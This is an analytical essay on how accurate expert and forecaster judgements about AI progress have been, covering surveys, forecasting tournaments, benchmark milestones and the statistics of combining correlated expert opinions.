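| Efficient learning | Partly overcome | Scaling |
| Brittle environments | Partly overcome | New training methods and added tools |
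| Continual learning | Still present | – |
| Concept formation | Too vague to judge | – |
| Conscious perception | Too vague to judge | – |

Grammar is the clearest success for scaling. According to Johnson, people chatting with the language model GPT-4.5 in a test reported in March 2025 judged it to be human 73% of the time, which would have been impossible if it couldn't form sentences. Such models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, before Cremer's interviews. Developers made many improvements afterwards, but fluent grammar came mainly from training larger models on more text.

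Mathematics progressed even faster. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Scaling alone didn't achieve this; developers also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and let them work longer on each question.

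Many of the new mathematical results came from connecting ideas in different fields, so the limitation in analogical reasoning also counts as overcome, although most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Theorising has improved less. Patel notes that the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find deep new fields of mathematics.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested AI agents on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Before the test, seven of the twelve coauthors who answered a survey expected a lack of creativity and judgement to be the main cause of any failure, and only one expected poor execution.

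AI systems now handle memory partly with tools. In retrieval-augmented generation, which the AAAI report describes, a program searches for relevant documents and passes them to the model, which can then answer using information it never learned in training. The quality of the answer is limited by the quality of the documents. Retrieval also doesn't change the model, so it falls short of a person's memory of past events.

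Large models learn efficiently in one sense, because they can pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. This ability grew with scale, but the models still need huge amounts of data in training. The clearest remaining gap is continual learning, which means learning as new data arrives. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result.

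"Brittle environments" are irregular, complex settings without clear rewards or quick feedback. Agents can now work through software projects for hours, but in November 2026 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was still predicting that AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam within a year. Concept formation is too vague to score because a model can explain and use an abstract concept correctly while experts still dispute whether it understands it. There is no accepted test for conscious perception.

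### Who was right?

Optimists and pessimists about deep learning can both cite the successes in mathematics. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, was already an established method in 2019, and one of Cremer's optimists had predicted business as usual with some good ideas and much more computing power. A pessimist could answer that scaling needed new ideas and that training models to reason was one of them.

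Tools raise a similar problem. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten concerns and argued that researchers would have to supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach AGI. A model that calls a search engine or a proof checker uses other techniques. But the model determines when to call them and how to use the results, so an optimist could argue that deep learning still does the important part. Cremer's interviewees disagreed about what deep learning includes, and Cremer expected its definition to change.

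Cremer and Whittlestone also used the interviews to map which abilities depend on which others, and looked for ones that would unlock many more. They suggested flexible memory and "symbol-like representations", which store ideas as separate parts that can be recombined. They thought these representations underlie grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. We can partly check their prediction that these two abilities would unlock many others.

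Neural networks have since gained grammar and mathematical reasoning. Either they developed something like these representations without anyone designing them, or the two abilities didn't need them. The map does better on memory, which Cremer and Whittlestone expected to make continual learning possible, since both are still incomplete. They drew the map themselves as a first illustration, without a panel of experts, so these results are weak evidence of what a full expert study would find.

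### Are these opinions informative?

Researchers work with AI systems every day, so they see failures that don't appear in product demonstrations. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of their own methods instead of asking them to list the steps to human-level AI, which they have no training to do. The interviews support this advice because continual learning, one of the limits researchers named in them, was a real problem in 2019. The AAAI report named it again in 2025, and it was still a problem in late 2026.

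Researchers also act on their opinions in their careers. Cremer and Whittlestone point out in *Artificial Canaries* (2021) that scientists who choose a research agenda are in effect betting on which advances have to come first. That choice is better evidence of sincerity than a survey answer, because someone who spends five years on a method presumably believes in it and loses a lot if it fails.

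Researchers can sincerely believe in the approach they have chosen and still be wrong, and they have a reason to defend it. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that machine-learning researchers may overrate the areas they work on, while people outside computer science may not know what current systems can do. The first problem could particularly affect the AAAI survey. Three quarters of those who answered its questions on embodied AI said the subject was at least somewhat relevant to their own research, and a similar share said embodiment was important to the future of the field. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field.

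The most serious objection is that no theory predicts which abilities scaling will produce. Scaling laws, the formulas for the regular fall in error as models grow, cover only the average error. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by 10%, the error falls from 1.00 to 0.90 to 0.81. The second increase takes ten times as much extra computing power as the first but reduces the error slightly less. *Position* and Russell both point to diminishing returns like these.

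A small fall in average error can make a large difference to what a model can do. In a calculation with 100 steps, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes correctly 90% of the time. The scaling laws don't predict which errors will disappear first, or whether those are the ones that matter for planning or research, so experts have to guess this whether they predict that scaling will succeed or fail.

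Experts' descriptions of today's failures deserve much more weight than their predictions that the failures will last. The interviewees who said in 2019 that networks couldn't handle mathematical proofs were describing a real weakness, but anyone who concluded that deep learning would never handle them was wrong within seven years. AAAI's 76% is also a prediction that today's failures will last, and it comes without the reasons we would need to check it.

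### Opinion in late 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, shortened his AI timelines in the second half of 2026. Early that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

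Patel's main reason was the progress in mathematics. AI is strongest where it can check its answers, which Patel thinks makes it better suited to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training recipe works, and they can run it to find out. On this view, AI can improve itself by trying a huge number of combinations of known ideas, without having to ask deep questions.

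There was also direct evidence of faster research. Patel cites METR, which found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

This argument is strongest for small experiments with clear results and weaker for ideas whose benefits only appear in very large training runs, because no company can afford thousands of such runs. The rejected papers in the July test also suggest that agents still struggle to judge what is worth trying.

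In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Such an explosion would require AI systems to keep improving AI research with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, with each improvement making the next one easier. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect this loop to continue for long. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of an explosion by the same date above 50%. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research around 2027, and AI's remaining weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

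Patel and Kokotajlo are closer to the pessimists' diagnosis than the dates suggest. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, and Kokotajlo agrees that they use data inefficiently. Both expect AI to help find the missing ideas. Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* quotes Song, one of the researchers behind a study of language models' reasoning failures, who considers neural networks clearly part of the route to AGI but doubts that scaling alone will fix every failure. The views of so few people can't show how AAAI's respondents would answer today.

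If AI systems built with current methods invent the method that reaches AGI, respondents who called scaling "unlikely" could say they were right because it took a new method, while those who disagreed could say that scaling produced the AI that invented it. A future survey could avoid this dispute by asking whether a system trained only with methods published by the day of the survey will reach AGI and, if it takes a new method, whether AI will have done most of the work of inventing it. Both questions would need a date and a definition of AGI.

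## How accurate have expert judgements about AI progress been?

Nobody can score AAAI's 76% result for accuracy yet, because the question had no deadline and most researchers don't think AGI has arrived. But experts have made many smaller predictions about AI, and enough of these can now be compared with what happened. In recent years, experts have mostly underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. How much this should affect our view of their other judgements depends on why they were wrong.

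### Political experts and early AI predictions

The best-known study of expert forecasting was about politics and economics rather than AI. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next, and wondered what "expert" could mean in that case (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 professional commentators and advisers in those fields. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

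On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. They were no better in their own specialities than outside them, and for events about five years away their accuracy fell close to chance.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in 2007 that Tetlock had deliberately left out easy questions. The study therefore showed that experts do badly on questions they find hard, not that they know little. The experts in it also beat a group of undergraduates by a wide margin. Caplan's objection is fair, but it gives little reason to trust AI surveys more, since they also tend to cover questions that researchers dispute.

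In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', and many people have cited this as proof that AI researchers have no special insight.

That second finding came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace pointed out in 2016 that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which could also describe a journalist quoting a professor. They agreed that this was a mistake. Even without the error, they could have learned little about accuracy, because human-level AI hadn't arrived. They could mark a prediction wrong only if its date had passed, and otherwise could mostly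 just compare predictions with each other.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has produced much better data on accuracy. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the institute held between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

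Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, too small to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, much as in Tetlock's earlier study. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

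AI didn't change slowly. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
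| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the Olympiad question as a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 for the experts. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

The experts did better on AI, but this may not be because they knew more. In climate technology, the experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, but their forecasts were less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields seem to expect more from their technology than outsiders do, which makes their forecasts more accurate than outsiders'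 only if the technology does well.

### Milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and we can now check some of the median estimates.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds as well as the best humans | 2019 | Not reached by 2023 |
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat top professionals in 2019 |
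| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 2022 | Not reached by 2023 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | Reached in 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2060 | Mostly reached in 2026 |

A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. The last row is marked "mostly" because the milestone includes choosing which theorems to prove, and AI's results so far have largely been solutions to problems people had already posed.

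In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". That was reasonable at the time, but it averaged errors in both directions, since researchers had been too optimistic about laundry and Angry Birds and too pessimistic about essays. AI's progress in mathematics has since tilted the errors much more towards pessimism.

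However, the table exaggerates how cautious researchers were. In 2026, we can check a milestone with a median date of 2050 only if it arrived early, so every late-dated milestone we can check makes researchers look too cautious. Even perfect forecasters would see half of all milestones arrive before their median dates. A fairer test compares how many milestones researchers expected by a given year with how many had arrived, which is roughly what the Asterisk essay did. Still, when a milestone was forecast to take 34 years and arrived 25 years early, the error is hard to explain by selection alone.

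The 2023 survey expanded the list to 39 milestones. Researchers gave AI at least an even chance of reaching several of them by 2028, including building a website that processes payments and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI agents could do both by 2026, slightly earlier than forecast. Researchers seem to have forecast progress in software engineering much better than in mathematics.

### What the 13-year shift implies

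Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The questions were almost identical, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes. But the later survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the change.

An expert's forecast can change by many years even if the earlier answer was reasonable. Suppose that in 2022 someone saw a one-in-three chance of fast progress, with HLMI equally likely in any year from 2030 to 2050, and a two-in-three chance of slow progress, with HLMI equally likely in any year from 2050 to 2100. Their median would be about 2062. If they then saw evidence that was three times as likely under fast progress as under slow, correct reasoning would raise their chance of fast progress to 60% and bring their median forward to about 2047. Moderately strong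 evidence would therefore justify a revision of about 16 years.

The shift suggests that 2060 was the middle of a very wide range of possibilities. Saying that researchers expected HLMI around 2060 made the estimate sound much firmer than it was, and the same is true of 2047.

The revisions are harder to defend. The median forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, even though GPT-3 had come out. It then moved a further 13 years in the year after the 2022 survey, when ChatGPT made similar technology famous. It seems more likely that many researchers hadn't been following progress outside their own area until everyone was talking about it than that most of the relevant news arrived in that single year. If they hadn't, the 2022 median was already out of date when they answered the survey.

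### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A monthly panel should notice news faster than a survey every few years, because its members can see their earlier mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* came out in 2025. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, some were in the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community, and the rest earned the title in public tournaments run by a company called Good Judgment.

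In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That is a bad miss, but the percentages make it look more precise than it is, because the set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two, so the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 were only about three problems apart.

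The panel did only slightly better in spring 2026 on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes with 80% success. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a new model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

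**FrontierMath** is a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems with four tiers of difficulty, the fourth much harder than the others. When the panel first answered questions about mathematics in 2025, models were solving fewer than 10% of the Tier 4 problems. By the end of 2025, models had reached about 40% on Tiers 1 to 3. Comparing a forecast for those tiers with a Tier 4 score would make the forecasters look far more accurate than they were.

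Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most other members' forecasts (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Models passed 32% a year early, and by September 2026 they had reached 94% in what appears to be the same series. Only 23% of the panel's experts had expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

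### A Millennium Prize problem

The panel's least accurate forecast may be about the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers.

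*OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI proved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026). The first result clearly counts as solving a problem. The second could count as solving or assisting, depending on how much Alpöge contributed, but the panel's wording covers both.

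A bigger complication is that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so OpenAI's proof can't win before September 2028. Many panelists who gave low numbers mentioned this rule, and if they took "solving" to mean winning the prize, a probability near zero for 2027 was correct. If a proof is enough, the median answer of 10% gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The 2030 forecast is less ambiguous because both proofs have time to win by then. Its score will be 0.64, which is still poor.

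Low forecasters also argued from history. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began, a rate of 0.04 a year. If that rate had continued, the chance of at least one more solution, by anyone, would have been

1 − *e*^(−0.04 × 2.3) ≈ 9% by the end of 2027, and
1 − *e*^(−0.04 × 5.3) ≈ 19% by the end of 2030.

These figures almost exactly match the panel's medians of 10% and 20%. The match may be a coincidence, since people reached their numbers in different ways. But the median expert's answer was about what you would get by assuming that AI would hardly change the pace of mathematics before 2030.

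The conference authors in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose results are now public, were less accurate than the panel. Todd reports that the median respondent, out of more than 1,000, expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, but it took less than two years. The panel's answers imply an even chance around 2037, though part of the difference must come from the looser wording of its question, which only required AI to help.

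A few people did predict it. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something like it, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". This is only weak evidence about Schmidt's judgement in general, because so many people make bold claims about AI that some will be right whatever happens.

### Todd's review and a survey that did well

Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts up to October 2026 finds the same pattern nearly everywhere. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

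Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion annualised by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

Todd gave a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off". Admitting this makes the review more believable, but Todd chose which forecasts to include, and they all come from one period of fast progress. Company leaders' forecasts would look accurate in any such period, whether the leaders understood the technology or were just promoting it, and we would need forecasts from a slow period to tell the difference.

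Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions about the state of AI at the end of 2025, which 421 people made in an open survey by the website AI Digest.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
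| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of its timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Later answers were much higher, and the 40% forecast combines them with the earlier ones. If everyone had answered a few weeks earlier, the forecast would have been far too low.

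These forecasters were also unusually bullish, as half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Even so, their revenue forecasts were off by almost half.

### One mistake or many?

These misses are not necessarily separate evidence that experts are too cautious. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI outcomes multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to about 1 in 500. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65.

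The four outcomes weren't independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models would improve. Someone who misjudged that would get all four wrong. For example, a forecaster might see a 10% chance of rapid progress and think each outcome has a 90% chance if it happens and no chance otherwise. Each outcome then has a 9% chance. But the chance of all four is 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6%, about a thousand times higher than the 0.09⁴ we would get by treating them as independent, so we learn little more about this forecaster from four misses than from one.

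The same applies to the number of forecasters. If *n* people's errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 300 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is just two. Combining forecasts still helps. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, because people's separate mistakes partly cancelled. A mistake they all share stays in the median.

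Forecasters seem to have shared several assumptions. Todd blames uncertainty over whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many forecasts, including Todd's own, fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they were too low because the new trend continued. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the score, and another doubling would take a model from 10% to 20%, not 12%, so people who added two points a year were bound to underestimate progress.

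The revenue forecasts were too low for a similar reason. Many AI Digest forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Their starting figure was also too low, because the survey gave OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. But Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

In mathematics, members of the institute's panel who gave low forecasts wrote that Millennium problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and that models can only apply known techniques. The pessimists in Cremer's interviews had said similar things about other abilities. Several of the panel members thought a solution would take an entirely new architecture.

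Forecasters learn, so the mistakes they shared in the past may not justify moving every current forecast a few years earlier. Todd stopped making the first two mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since. Members of the institute's panel have also revised their views. Among experts who answered the same question in 2025 and again in spring 2026, the share who thought AI's most likely impact by 2040 was that of a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. Applying last year's correction to this year's forecasts could therefore correct for the same mistakes twice. And if all forecasters now extend the faster trend, a slowdown would make their forecasts too early.

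### From benchmarks to whole paths

The panel's longest forecasts can't be scored for many years. In forecasts published in June 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so without that assumption the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%. The superforecasters' median was 2047. They were the more cautious group in 2022 and are now, if anything, slightly less cautious than the experts.

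Their poor record on benchmarks gives us some reason to doubt these dates, but the evidence that short-term accuracy carries over to long-term forecasts is weak. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

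One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades without expecting slow progress on tests, because Erdil doubts the tests measure the abilities AI would need to automate the economy. High scores can't refute that view. AI has not had a large effect on GDP so far, which fits Erdil's view quite well but also fits the view that such effects come late and suddenly.

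A benchmark result is stronger evidence about a development path when people have said in advance what the path implies. Some panelists said that solving a Millennium problem would need an entirely new architecture. They were wrong unless the systems behind the proofs count as an entirely new architecture. That should lower our confidence in the broader claim that current methods can't produce original ideas. It has little bearing on the claim that current methods can't learn continuously or control a robot, because those are separate obstacles to AGI.

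Forecasters can also write down a whole path and check it as time passes. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others did this in 2025 with AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within about three years. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. By July, the figure was about 75%. The scenario's measurable predictions were therefore too fast, at a time when most forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress.

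Some measurements were ahead of even the scenario. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's effect on the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. A single grade for the whole path would hide that real progress was behind the scenario on most measurements but ahead on this one, which matters most for whether the rest of the scenario happens.

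Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows it down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They work together, and they all changed their minds because of METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, a figure METR says could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If that estimate is wrong, they are probably all wrong, so their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than any one of their forecasts.

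## How far should such a survey change a reader's mind?

A survey of researchers is evidence about a development path only if their answers depend on whether the path will work. If they would doubt current methods just as often whether or not those methods eventually reach AGI, we learn nothing from their doubt. If their answers do depend on it, we can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to work out how much we learn.

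Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that current methods will reach AGI, and then hears that most researchers doubt it. The following numbers are invented. If the path is going to fail, there is an 80% chance that most researchers doubt it today. If it is going to work, there is still a 60% chance, because researchers often doubt methods that later succeed. The reader's new belief in the path should be

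(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%.

On these numbers, a majority like AAAI's 76% moves the reader's estimate by only seven points. The change would be larger if the researchers were better informed. If there were only a 20% chance that most of them would doubt a path that works, the same result would take the reader's estimate from 50% to 20%. People who disagree about how seriously to take a survey often disagree about this chance, and researchers' recent record on AI is a reason to put it nearer 60% than 20%.

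On the first set of numbers, finding that most researchers believed in the path would have been stronger evidence than finding that most doubted it. A survey would find a majority of believers 40% of the time if the path was going to work and 20% of the time if it wasn't, so this result would have raised the reader's belief to 67%. If researchers tend to be sceptical whether or not a path will work, a survey that finds them confident is more informative than one that finds them doubtful.

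Readers can also count the same evidence twice. Someone who already knew that many researchers were sceptical has probably allowed for it in the 50%. Similarly, five news stories about the AAAI survey all report the same evidence.

### Why 475 answers may count as five

Hundreds of answers would move a reader much further if they were independent. Suppose each researcher has an 80% chance of doubting a path that will fail and a 60% chance of doubting one that will work, and that 361 of 475 (76%) express doubt. Each doubter would then multiply the odds that the path works by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each of the other 114 would multiply them by 0.4/0.2 = 2. A reader who started at 50% would end up at about one in 60 billion.

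Researchers who answer such a survey read the same papers and watch the same systems fail, so a reader who treats their answers as independent will be too sure of the conclusion. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu model the agreement between judges, and the overlap in the cues the judges rely on is central to their model.

If *n* people's errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of *r* with each other, the error of their average has a variance of

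σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains, the second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first doesn't. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent people the group is equivalent to, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), as in the earlier example of 300 experts. This number cannot exceed 1/*r*, and Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. With a correlation of 0.2, 475 answers are equivalent to 475/95.8, or about five, independent answers.

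| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 25 people | 475 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 475 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 19.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If individual forecasts of a date are typically off by 10 years, the average of 475 independent forecasts would be off by about half a year. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the average would be off by about 4.5 years, roughly the same as for five independent forecasts. Scaling the doubters' evidence down to five independent answers in the same proportions leaves the reader at about 44% instead of one in 60 billion. This adjustment is rough because the formula applies to averages, not votes.

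It also hardly matters whether all 475 of AAAI's respondents answered the question about AGI or only about 160. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 160 answers give as much information as 4.9 independent ones, and adding 450 similar researchers to a group of 25 adds less than one independent answer. Survey authors gain much more by finding people who know different things. Adding 25 people whose errors are unrelated to the first group's would double the number of independent answers, from 4.3 to 8.6.

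### Estimating the correlation

The 0.2 in this example is a guess. To estimate the real figure, a researcher needs many questions with known answers, all put to the same people. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) used such data from expert panels run by Delft University of Technology. They recorded whether each expert's central estimate for each question was too high or too low, then calculated how strongly these errors were correlated.

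In a nuclear safety study of how released material disperses, the average correlation among eight experts was 0.55. Among five investment managers forecasting Dutch office rents, it was 0.32. By the formula, the eight experts were equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts, and the five managers to about 2.2. These figures are rough because recording only "too high" or "too low" discards the size of each error.

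Kallen and Cooke could rule out independence in only about half of the panels, which they considered weaker evidence of correlation than many would have expected. But the panels in which they couldn't rule it out tended to have fewer test questions, so those panels may just have had too little data. The method also can't calculate a correlation for an expert who is too high on every question, because the answers don't vary. It would therefore miss the shared error in a group of AI researchers who forecast every milestone too late.

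AI surveys seldom produce the data needed even for this method. Most ask each person a few questions once, often anonymously, and the correct answers won't be known for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel is an exception, since many of its questions now have known answers. Even there, the correlation on questions about next year's benchmarks could differ from the correlation on questions about AGI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research in which the correlation in human crowds typically ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. AI researchers have more in common than most crowds, so 0.2 could well be too low for them.

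### Weighting experts by test questions

An analyst can give more weight to experts who do well on a test. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model. For each quantity, experts give a central estimate and a range that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of falling above. Some of the questions are test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know.

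With 20 test questions, an expert who judges uncertainty well should have about two true values fall outside their ranges. An expert with eight outside is badly overconfident. The analyst scores how well the results match the stated percentages and multiplies this by a score for narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product determines the expert's weight.

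In Kallen and Cooke's two examples, weighting the experts worked better than treating them equally. The weighted panel scored 0.44 in the dispersion study, compared with 0.13 for the equally weighted panel. In the study of office rents, the scores were 0.28 and 0.02, though the weighted result there came from a single expert. However, Kallen and Cooke seem to have scored the panels on the same questions they used to set the weights, which favours weighting. A fairer test would set the weights with some of the questions and score the panels on the rest.

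An analyst can also adjust for the correlation between experts, but the evidence is mixed. The adjustment Kallen and Cooke tried did far worse than equal weights in the dispersion study and about the same in the other. In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) examined all the Delft studies and found that, where experts' answers were correlated, models that included the correlation produced better forecasts. According to *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, one reason simple averages often perform well is that estimating skill and correlation from a short record introduces errors.

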